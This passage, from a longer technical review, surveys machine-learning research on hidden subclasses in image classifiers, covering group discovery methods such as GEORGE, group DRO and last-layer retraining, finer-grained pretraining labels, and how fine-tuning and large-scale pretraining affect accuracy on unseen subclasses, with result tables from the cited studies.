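On the skin lesions, GEORGE helped measure performance on subclasses but did not improve it through training. Nearly half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE had no labels for the patch or for biopsies, but it separated the images with a patch from the rest. In 70% of trials, it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied lesions, so a threshold chosen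 from the overall figure would work poorly for them. Giving group DRO the true patch labels did not help either. It failed to reduce even the training loss on lesions without a patch, and Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify.

Mislabelled pictures can also look like a hidden subclass, because a network appears to get many of them wrong. When Sohoni and colleagues added wrong labels, a slightly modified GEORGE still helped, but only while there were fewer mislabelled pictures than pictures in the smallest subclass.

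### Later methods

Newer methods find better groups. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) built a branching network. After each round of training, it sends correctly classified images to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, each with its own classifier. The methods they compare include ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each answer, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on data balanced between groups.

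| Method | True group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Easy/hard tree | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| DFR | validation set | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Many of these figures come from earlier papers with different setups, so small differences mean little. But methods without group labels have clearly closed most of the gap on these two benchmarks. On the biopsied skin lesions, no method in the comparison beat standard training by more than 0.005 AUC.

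The benchmarks suit this approach because the network relies heavily on one misleading cue. Garg and colleagues calculate that if 95% of pictures have the usual background and the network follows the background 98% of the time, 72% of its errors will come from the unusual 5%. They note that the method won't isolate a minority whose own features are easy to learn. A subclass with only a moderately higher error rate is also hard to isolate, as the example with 17% of the errors suggests.

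In *Beyond Metadata*, group DRO on inferred groups had the lowest worst-group accuracy of five methods on medical images of the eye, skin and chest, although the paper says that group DRO is less suited to this setting. The paper's own method, CAPRA, predicts named properties such as age band or image quality from the image, and corrects the predictions using a small labelled set. With groups based on these properties, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the chest images rose from 48.1% to 61.4%, but DFR's fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Named properties make the groups easier to interpret, but limit the search to properties someone thought to name.

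### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In a 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues tested whether discovered groups could help monitor a medical classifier. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They clustered the validation images into 15 groups, using both the classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on pictures and captions. They then assigned the 22,281 test images to these groups.

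| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from records |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.91 |

Some of the discovered groups make clinical sense. In a group with many heavy men, the network found only about one enlarged heart in ten. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Other groups remain unexplained. Two of these both had many tubes and other support devices, yet the network's sensitivity differed by 24 points between them.

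To test the method, the researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to the X-rays, each appearing in 80% of positive training images and 20% of negative ones. The method separated all four combinations and measured the resulting accuracy gaps well. It can therefore recover a strong visual shortcut, but real subclasses may be subtler.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

The group with the lowest accuracy had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the network correctly clears) of only 0.02, so the network flagged almost every image in it. In any group made up only of flagged images, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0 by definition, and accuracy equals the share of patients who have the condition, here 61%.

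The network's overall accuracy was 0.87, its sensitivity 0.47 and its specificity 0.94, which implies that about 15% of the patients had an enlarged heart. If we split the images into those the network flagged as showing an enlarged heart and those it didn't, its accuracy is about 0.58 on the first group and 0.91 on the second. This split uses only the network's answers, yet it produces about the same range of accuracy as the 15 discovered groups. A wide range is therefore weak evidence that the method has found meaningful subclasses.

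Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in prevalence (the share of patients with the condition) affect accuracy, and they point out that sensitivity and AUC, which don't depend on prevalence, also varied. But clustering on predictions affects sensitivity directly, because the model will miss most of the positive cases in a group of images with low predicted probabilities. AUC is less affected, and only the group of flagged images had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining images.

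An earlier study by the same team supports this concern. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, scored how well an image fits a group as

P(group) · P(features | group) · P(prediction | group)^γ

A larger γ gives the classifier's predictions more influence on the grouping. As the researchers raised γ, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew, but beyond a certain point the groups matched known attributes less well. They set γ to 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions, just before that match fell sharply. The worst skin-lesion group had 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions and an accuracy of 5%, so the network must have classified nearly all the benign lesions as malignant. A clinic would want to know about such a cluster of false alarms, but the cluster may not correspond to any kind of lesion. Comparing the discovered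 groups with groups based on predictions alone would show how much the image features add.

The evidence would be stronger if training on a discovered group helped patients whom someone had identified independently. In a small test of this in the 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier with group DRO, using membership of the pacemaker-heavy group as the group label, and tested it on 200 images that other researchers had labelled for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With 200 images, the sampling error on each figure is about three points or more, so the improvement is encouraging but could be due to chance.

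### Comparing the training methods

The large comparison by Yang and colleagues covered 20 methods, including several related to GEORGE but not GEORGE itself. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the methods had no group labels for training or validation, so group DRO had to use the superclasses as its groups. "Just train twice" trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the pictures that the first got wrong. Classifier retraining (CRT), like DFR, keeps the features and retrains the last layer on balanced data.

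| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Living-17 | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Just train twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Retraining the last layer gave the best averages, which fits the evidence that features often contain information the original last layer doesn't use well. Using errors to find hard pictures barely helped on average and lowered accuracy on CelebA. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, just train twice had group labels for the validation pictures and scored 81.1% on CelebA instead of 48.3%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that validation labels account for much of the method's success.

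Developers without group labels can still choose well among versions of a network. Yang and colleagues found that when they chose the version with the highest accuracy on its worst superclass, its worst-group accuracy was on average only 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below. They also found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of the cases they assigned to that class were wrong. A medical program with higher worst-group accuracy could therefore miss fewer patients but raise more false alarms.

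### Subclasses with no examples

None of these methods can find a subclass that is missing from the data. Clustering only divides up the pictures it receives, and a missing subclass produces no errors that could reveal it. Group DRO can't protect such a subclass either, because there are no examples on which to compute its loss.

Even a change within a known group can sharply reduce a method's accuracy. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, one method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA than the paper's own method, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

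Discovered groups could also give false reassurance about a new subclass. Bissoto and colleagues suggest assigning each new patient to one of the groups and warning the doctor if the classifier did badly on that group in validation. But the clustering assigns every image to a group, so a patient with an unfamiliar condition would join whichever group fits best, even though its accuracy was measured on patients with other conditions. If the classifier did well on that group, the doctor would get no warning.

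This changes once a hospital has collected enough images of the new kind. The version of the method that Bissoto and colleagues use groups images without using diagnoses, so the new images could form a cluster before anyone has labelled them. A specialist would still have to diagnose at least some of the patients to measure the classifier's accuracy on that cluster.

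## Training with finer labels than the task needs

GEORGE has to infer the subclasses. If people have already labelled them, developers can train a network on the subclass labels and merge its predictions afterwards, so that "poodle" and "terrier" both count as "dog". The network then learns distinctions the task doesn't need, and it isn't obvious that this should help. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), Hong, Cui and colleagues gave a mathematical account of why it might, which they developed further in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024).

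### Common features and rare ones

Nearly all dogs share some features, such as the shape of the muzzle, and a network can separate most dogs from most cats by those alone. A Dalmatian's spots also show that the animal is a dog, but they appear in few of the pictures labelled "dog". Once the network relies on muzzles, its loss is close to zero, and learning about spots would barely lower it. With breed labels, learning about spots lowers the loss more, because the shared features don't distinguish a Dalmatian from a poodle. Spots are also as common as muzzles in the pictures labelled "Dalmatian".

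In Hong and colleagues' model, a picture consists of patches, each a list of d numbers. Every feature is a direction in d-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others. Each superclass has one common feature, and each of its k subclasses has a feature of its own. A patch that shows feature v has the value

x = α · v + ζ

where α is close to 1 and ζ is random noise. There are two kinds of picture:

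- An easy picture has several patches with the common feature of its superclass and about as many with the feature of its subclass. The rest are noise.
- A hard picture lacks the common feature. It still has the subclass feature, along with faint traces of the other superclass's common feature and one patch of much stronger noise.

An easy picture of a Dalmatian might show the whole dog. A hard one might be a close-up of its coat, with a fold of skin that looks slightly like a cat's ear. The network trains only on easy pictures, with equal numbers from every subclass.

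Suppose there are 20 breeds of dog and 20 of cat, and each training step uses 400 pictures. All 200 dogs show a muzzle and 10 show spots, so with coarse labels the network's response to muzzles grows about 20 times as fast as its response to spots. Each picture's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Muzzles soon bring p close to 1 for every dog, and both responses nearly stop growing while the response to spots is still weak. With breed labels, all 10 pictures labelled "Dalmatian" show both features, so the two responses grow at about the same rate.

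The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to a hard Dalmatian with a cat-like trace at a tenth of full strength.

| | Coarse labels | Breed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a common feature at full strength | 10 | 5 |
| Response to spots | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dog score for the hard Dalmatian | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cat score from the trace | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer | cat | dog |

The breed-trained network has 40 scores instead of two. To get a superclass answer in the model, Hong and colleagues take the highest score within each superclass and compare the two:

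dog score = max(Dalmatian, poodle, terrier, …)

cat score = max(Persian, Siamese, …)

The network doesn't have to get the breed right, since a Dalmatian classified as a poodle still counts as a dog. Other researchers add up the probabilities within each superclass, which can give a different answer. If a network gives 40% to Dalmatian, 5% to all other dogs, 30% to Persian and 25% to Siamese, the highest single score is for a dog breed, but the total for cats is higher, at 55% to 45%.

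Hong and colleagues proved that with coarse labels, the error on easy pictures approaches zero as d grows, but the error on hard pictures stays above a positive constant. Longer training doesn't help, at least for any number of steps polynomial in d. With subclass labels, both errors approach zero. The coarse-label result requires enough subclasses to make each subclass feature rare, while the subclass-label result requires the number of subclasses, k, to be at most d^0.4.

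The proof covers a two-layer network with a fixed last layer and separate detectors for every label, whereas real networks share features between labels. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that training only on easy pictures exaggerates the effect. The theory may still be compatible with the evidence that coarsely trained networks often represent subclasses, because a probe could detect a response to spots that is too weak to decide the network's answer.

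### Accuracy by number of labels

For their largest experiment, Hong and colleagues used ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, with 12.7 million training pictures and 21,843 labels. They made coarser versions by replacing each label with one a fixed number of steps higher in WordNet. They trained a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on each version, then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on the final task's labels. The two final tasks were recognising the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and deciding whether a picture showed a living thing.

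| Labels in first stage | 1,000 classes, whole network fine-tuned | 1,000 classes, only last layer trained | Living thing or not, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% | 93.44% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% | 93.24% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% | 93.30% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% | 93.03% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% | 92.69% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% | 92.45% |
| 2 | – | – | 92.10% |

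A vision transformer trained only on the 1,000 classes reached 77.91%, so the version with 519 labels gained nothing from about ten times as many pictures. But the 1,000-class results are a poor test of labels finer than the task needs, because the coarser versions removed distinctions that the task required. For example, beagles and bloodhounds are separate classes in the task, but one step up in WordNet both are hounds.

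The living-thing task needs only two labels, so it is a better test. Training on the finest labels reduced the error by about a sixth, from 7.90% to 6.56%, though Hong and colleagues ran the first stage only once for each set of labels. The gain also depended on fine-tuning the whole network. When they froze the features and trained only a new last layer, the network trained on the finest labels reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the one trained on two labels.

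Hong and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using 500,000 iNaturalist photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Both training stages used the same photographs, so only the labels in the first stage differed. The table shows the error on the 11 groups.

| Labels in first stage | ResNet-34 error | ResNet-50 error |
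|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.25% | 4.43% |
| 13 | 5.40% | 4.44% |
| 51 | 5.10% | 4.36% |
| 273 | 4.83% | 4.22% |
| 1,103 | 4.79% | 4.20% |
| 4,884 | 4.82% | 4.23% |
| 6,485 | 4.84% | 4.33% |

At best, finer labels removed about 9% of ResNet-34's errors and 5% of ResNet-50's. ResNet-34's improvement is much larger than the variation between runs, but the slight rise beyond 1,103 labels may be chance. Training ResNet-34 on the 11 groups in both stages instead of once lowered its error from 5.87% to 5.25%, a larger reduction than the finer labels then added.

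Other ways of making finer labels worked less well. With random finer labels, ResNet-34's error was between 6.1% and 6.6%, worse than with no finer labels. Hong and colleagues also made labels by clustering features from CLIP. Clustering separately within each of the 11 groups reduced the error to 5.14% at best, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from the biological labels. Clustering across the whole collection, which could mix the groups, never beat the 11 original labels. These results are discouraging for developers who hope to replace missing subclass labels with clusters, although GEORGE uses its clusters differently.

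Splitting each of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes into two, four or eight clusters didn't help either. The error was at least 23.4%, compared with 23.28% without the split. Hong and colleagues think the clusters contained too few pictures, since each class has only about a thousand.

### When coarse labels do better

Finer labels can also lower accuracy. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) took eight classes from each of several small-image datasets and grouped them into two superclasses. They trained one network on the two superclass labels and another on the eight class labels, summing the second network's probabilities within each superclass to get its prediction. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer. The eight-label network was more accurate than the two-label network when there were few training images, but less accurate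 when there were many. Larger networks benefited more from the finer labels.

To explain this, Pirovano and colleagues split the loss into two parts. If ŷ is the probability that the network gives to the correct subclass and Ŷ is the total for its superclass, then

−log ŷ = −log Ŷ + log(Ŷ / ŷ)

The left side is the loss with subclass labels. On the right, the first term is the loss with superclass labels, and the second is a penalty for confusing subclasses within the superclass. Suppose that for a picture of a Dalmatian, a network assigns a probability of 60% to Dalmatian, 30% to other dogs and 10% to cats. The loss is 0.51, and about four-fifths of it comes from confusing breeds.

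When training pictures are scarce, many networks fit the superclass labels, and the penalty favours one that also separates the subclasses. Pirovano and colleagues think this often leads to better features. The superclass labels already constrain the network tightly when pictures are plentiful, and the penalty can then pull it towards distinctions that don't matter.

How much those distinctions matter depends on what the researchers call boundary redundancy. A network that separates cats and dogs from cars and trucks doesn't need to learn the boundary between cats and dogs, but it does if the superclasses are "cat or truck" and "dog or car". In tests on CIFAR-10, subclass labels consistently helped with the second grouping but never with the first.

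Pirovano and colleagues had no general way to measure redundancy in photographs, so they also made an artificial dataset where they could set it exactly. Its points lay on eight concentric rings that alternated between two superclasses. When every ring was its own subclass, the subclass and superclass boundaries were the same, and training on subclasses was never worse than training on superclasses. The advantage of subclass training shrank as the researchers spread each subclass over several rings.

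Finer labels are likely to help less with ordinary categories, which usually group things that look alike. Pirovano and colleagues found that subclass labels brought little benefit when a linear classifier could already separate the superclasses well. Developers could check for this before paying for finer labels.

The iNaturalist groups are also natural categories, yet finer labels helped there. One reason may be that Hong and colleagues used much larger networks. They also fine-tuned those networks on the broad groups, which could have removed useless distinctions. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the trend reversed when Pirovano and colleagues tested AlexNet, a larger image network. They don't yet know why.

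### Subclasses that were absent from training

The hard Dalmatians in the theory are unusual pictures of a breed that the network saw in training. The model gives no reason to expect that breed labels also help with breeds the network never saw. In the model, a new breed's feature is at right angles to everything the network has learned, so neither the coarsely trained network nor the breed-trained one has learned anything useful about it. Both should still recognise a dog if the picture also shows a muzzle.

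Real breeds overlap more than those in the model, where all features are unrelated. A network that learned to recognise drooping ears from one breed might use them to recognise another. Better results on unseen subclasses are therefore possible, but they need separate evidence. Hong and colleagues left for future work the case where the two stages use different kinds of picture.

Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) tested networks on unseen subclasses in three of the BREEDS tasks in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, but the labels they added were broader than the tasks' superclasses. For a picture of a dog, the network also had to predict "mammal" and "carnivore", and it was never trained on breed labels.

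Their ResNet-18 had a separate output for each level of the hierarchy. The loss at each level counted only if the network had got every broader level right:

loss at level l = V · ℓ(prediction at level l, label at level l)

where V is 1 if all the broader answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A dog that the network takes for a reptile therefore trains only the broadest output until the network corrects that mistake. The table shows accuracy on unseen subclasses, including two further sets that Mukherjee and colleagues made for Living-17.

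| Task | Ordinary training | Hierarchical training | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 57.02% | 60.53% | 3.51 |
| Living-17, second set | 53.54% | 56.60% | 3.06 |
| Living-17, third set | 53.04% | 55.62% | 2.58 |
| Entity-30 | 49.62% | 50.32% | 0.70 |
| Non-living-26 | 42.06% | 42.93% | 0.87 |

These figures are averages of three or five runs without margins of error, and the two gains below one point could easily be due to chance. On Living-17, an earlier method that also trains an output at every level, but without the condition, achieved about half of the gain, reaching 58.8%.

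Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct one in the hierarchy, counting correct answers as zero. Hierarchical training cut the average distance on Living-17 by about 11%. The lower error rate alone would have cut it by about 8%, so the remaining mistakes were only slightly closer to the right answer. They didn't test a scrambled hierarchy, so some of the benefit may come from having extra outputs rather than from what the broader labels mean.

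A second approach uses the hierarchy to arrange the features. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy* (2023) introduced a training term that rewards a high correlation, across all pairs of subclasses, between their distance in the hierarchy and the distance between their average features. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport*, pointed out that an average can misrepresent a subclass whose features form several groups. They replaced the distance between averages with the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one subclass's set of features into another's.

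Zeng and colleagues trained their networks on subclass labels and added up the probabilities within each superclass. Superclass accuracy was as follows.

| Dataset | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, with best hierarchy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.58% | 87.30% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.17% | 43.09% | 44.29% |
| iNaturalist | 94.63% | 38.81% | 41.01% |

Even with subclass labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was half as high on unseen subclasses as on seen ones. The hierarchy term closed little of this gap. The last column shows the best of four versions of the term, and one of the others lowered the iNaturalist figure to 36.94%.

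Finer labels don't close the gap on these datasets, but they may narrow it. The main comparison can't show whether they do, because it includes no network trained on superclass labels alone. A direct test would be to train two networks on the same BREEDS source images, one with subclass labels and one with superclass labels, and compare them on the target subclasses.

Some evidence comes from a different kind of shift, a change of camera. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, trained networks on ImageNet with between 5 and 1,000 labels, then fine-tuned them to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They measured robustness by comparing the networks' performance on new cameras with what their results on familiar cameras would predict. Robustness fell slightly when the number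 of labels was cut from 1,000 to 232, fell no further down to 37, and fell again at 17. Even with five labels, the networks were more robust than those not trained on ImageNet first. The number of ImageNet pictures affected robustness more than the number of labels. The species were the same at the old and new cameras, so the study doesn't test unseen subclasses.

A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect more images than to pay for finer labels. The experiments don't allow a proper comparison of costs, because they used existing human-made labels. Hong and colleagues report that one first-stage training run took about two hours on 16 specialised chips for iNaturalist and up to two days on 64 for ImageNet-21k. To make finer labels cheaper, they suggest using a language model to divide each coarse label into kinds and a model that answers questions about images to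 sort the images into those kinds. Their results with random labels and clusters suggest that this would help only if the new labels followed real differences relevant to the task.

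## How large-scale pretraining changes the gap

Developers can start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of pictures instead of paying for finer labels. If that collection contained papillons, the network may compute similar features for papillons and bloodhounds, even if nobody labelled either "dog". A last layer trained to label bloodhounds as dogs will then probably give papillons the same label.

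Pretraining doesn't require class labels. MoCo-v2 learns from pictures alone by matching altered copies of the same picture, while OpenAI's CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Networks trained without labels can preserve fine distinctions well. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots the features of 11 fine-grained ImageNet categories from three superclasses. DINOv2, which also learns from pictures alone, separated the categories more clearly than CLIP. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that a caption describes the picture as a whole and gives the network little reason to keep the details.

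### Results on Living-17 and Entity-30

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting a pretrained ResNet-50 to two BREEDS tasks: training a linear probe on frozen features, fine-tuning the whole network, and training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network. All three used labelled pictures of the source subclasses only.

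| Task | Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.8% | 19.3 | 80% |
| Living-17 | Linear probe | 96.5% | 82.2% | 14.3 | 85% |
| Living-17 | Probe, then fine-tuning | 97.8% | 82.6% | 15.2 | 84% |
| Entity-30 | Full fine-tuning | 93.6% | 60.7% | 32.9 | 65% |
| Entity-30 | Linear probe | 90.6% | 63.2% | 27.4 | 70% |
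| Entity-30 | Probe, then fine-tuning | 93.7% | 62.3% | 31.4 | 66% |

Without pretraining, the same network design had gaps of 34.2 points on Living-17 and 38.1 on Entity-30. Pretraining with a linear probe therefore removed 58% of the gap on Living-17 but only 28% on Entity-30. Part of the reason may be that some of Entity-30's superclasses are hard to infer from appearance. For example, "fruit" includes acorns, and a network that recognizes acorns can't tell from their appearance that the benchmark labels them as fruit.

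The choice of last layer also matters on Entity-30. When Kumar and colleagues used target pictures to set the penalty on large weights, the linear probe's target accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.2%. A developer without target pictures can't do this, but the result shows that the features could support a better classifier than the one chosen on source subclasses.

On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues also tried other pretrained networks. The table gives accuracy on the target subclasses.

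| Pretrained network | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| MoCo-v1, an earlier version | 66% | 71% | – |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 67.3% | 77.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 87.6% | 81.5% | 86.1% |

The best result in the table, 87.6%, leaves a gap of 9.9 points. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 did worse than the MoCo-v2 version, although CLIP trained on about 400 million captioned images and MoCo-v2 on just over a million. This may be because MoCo-v2's images came from ImageNet, which is also the source of the test, but the two models also differ in training method.

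### How fine-tuning distorts features

It is surprising that full fine-tuning did worse than a linear probe on most of these target subclasses, since fine-tuning can adjust everything the probe can and more. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simple model that predicts a number, in which the network's output is

f(x) = v · (Bx)

B turns the input x into features, and v is the last layer. An invented example with one feature shows what goes wrong. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The source examples all have x₂ = 0, whereas the target examples vary in x₂. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature already equals the correct output, so the last layer only has to multiply it by v = 1.

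1. Training changes b₂ only in response to examples in which x₂ isn't zero. The source data contain none, so b₂ stays at 1.
2. The new last layer starts with an arbitrary v, so the outputs are wrong at first. Training corrects them by changing v and b₁ together until v · b₁ = 1. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays constant along the way.
3. Once v · b₁ = 1, the source outputs are right and training stops, usually before v reaches 1, because b₁ has done part of the work.
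4. For the target input (0, 1), the output is v · b₂, which equals v. It is wrong by however far v is from 1.

| Method | v at start | v at end | b₁ at end | Output for source input (1, 0) | Output for target input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

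The correct output is 1 in both columns. Fine-tuning gets the source input right every time, but it changes the feature in only one of the two directions. Kumar and colleagues call this distortion. After the probing stage, the last layer starts fine-tuning at v = 1. The source error is then already zero, so fine-tuning leaves b₁ at its pretrained value.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for many features. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the linear probe's error on target data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. When the features are flawed, fine-tuning does better on source data because it can repair them. The paper's proof that probing before fine-tuning prevents distortion covers only perfect features, for which the probe alone would be enough.

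Measurements on real networks partly fit this account. In the simple model, features don't change in directions missing from the training data, but after full fine-tuning on Living-17, the features of target images had moved almost as much as those of source images (0.0167 and 0.0188 on average). The results of training the last layer first support the account more strongly. Features then moved by only about 0.001, and target accuracy rose by nearly five points. Two other ways of limiting the change, a higher learning rate for the last layer and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, raised target accuracy to 80.4% and 80.0%. The model also predicts that fine-tuning will do better when the pretrained features are poor, as it did with MoCo-v1.

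Later work has found both larger and smaller accuracy losses from fine-tuning, though it tested familiar classes in unfamiliar forms rather than new subclasses. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a vision transformer pretrained on two billion captioned pictures cut its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 68.8% to 25.6%. The model was fine-tuned on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs much like ImageNet's.

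Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, adapted CLIP with 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. On four shifted test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, slightly below the linear probe's 60.7%. Fine-tuning only the top four layers did best, at 61.8%. Full fine-tuning's small shortfall is roughly what the theory would predict, because the last layer started from CLIP's features for the class names instead of random numbers.

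### Which failures pretraining can fix

Better features can't correct every failure. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every test picture could plausibly have come from the training data, but the proportions differ. For example, 90% of the cats might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors in the training pictures, with the pattern reversed in the test pictures. In an out-of-support shift, the test pictures contain something new, such as night scenes when all the training pictures were taken by day.

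Their theoretical case is a classifier with a single layer of weights w. They proved that training from initial weights w_init ends at

ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init)

The term w*_ref depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights that is orthogonal to every training example, and training does not change it. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's predictions only on inputs that have a component outside the span of the training examples. On those inputs, pretraining helps or hurts depending on whether the pretrained weights are right.

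This model has no distortion because training can't change the weights in unfamiliar directions, even indirectly. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the last layer multiplies both familiar and unfamiliar directions, so fitting the source data can make the output worse on other data.

To test the idea on images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. They created four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when the colour tint paired with each label in training no longer matched it, or when the label frequencies changed. It gave substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had random tints absent from training. Pretraining also helped much more with some natural shifts than others. Among 55 pretrained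 networks, the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points, while some networks did far better on sketches.

By this reasoning, pretraining should help more with a subclass that is absent from the training data than with one that is rare. Reweighting helps more with the rare subclass, so developers might use both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained network with DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, to classify satellite images from later years and under-represented regions. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination did better than either alone.

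Yang and colleagues' finding that larger pretraining datasets raise worst-group accuracy does not necessarily contradict this. Pretraining also raises accuracy on familiar data, and effective robustness counts only gains beyond what that improvement would predict.

In the experiment most relevant to subclasses, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness, presumably because the network still used gender to predict hair colour. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 64 pictures, consisting of 32 photographs of women and a copy of each, edited to change only the hair colour from blond to another colour or the reverse. This gave both high overall accuracy and high effective robustness across the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The 64 pictures included no men, so blond men were a subclass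 absent from fine-tuning. The pretrained network labelled them more accurately than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data, but CLIP had almost certainly seen many blond men in pretraining.

### Coverage or generalization

The BREEDS results have the same problem. According to the appendix of Kumar and colleagues' paper, the MoCo-v2 network was pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection, which also supplies the images in Living-17 and Entity-30. The pretraining images therefore included papillons, polar bears and the other target subclasses, though Kumar and colleagues point out that the network was not given their labels. Their theory also assumes features that are good for both source and target data, and they say one way to get such features is to pretrain on data that cover both.

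The 82.2% on Living-17 is thus good evidence that a network can extend the label "dog" to a breed whose appearance it learned in pretraining, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a breed that was missing from pretraining too. The comparison is even harder with CLIP, since a caption such as "my papillon, the best dog in the world" would directly link the breed to the label. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't count such captions.

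Su and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control. On a task with 25 superclasses, they compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The test subclasses came from the larger ImageNet collection and were not among those 1,000. Pretraining reduced the accuracy gap by only 2.3 points, from 30.3 to 28.0, compared with a reduction of about 20 points for the linear probe on Living-17.

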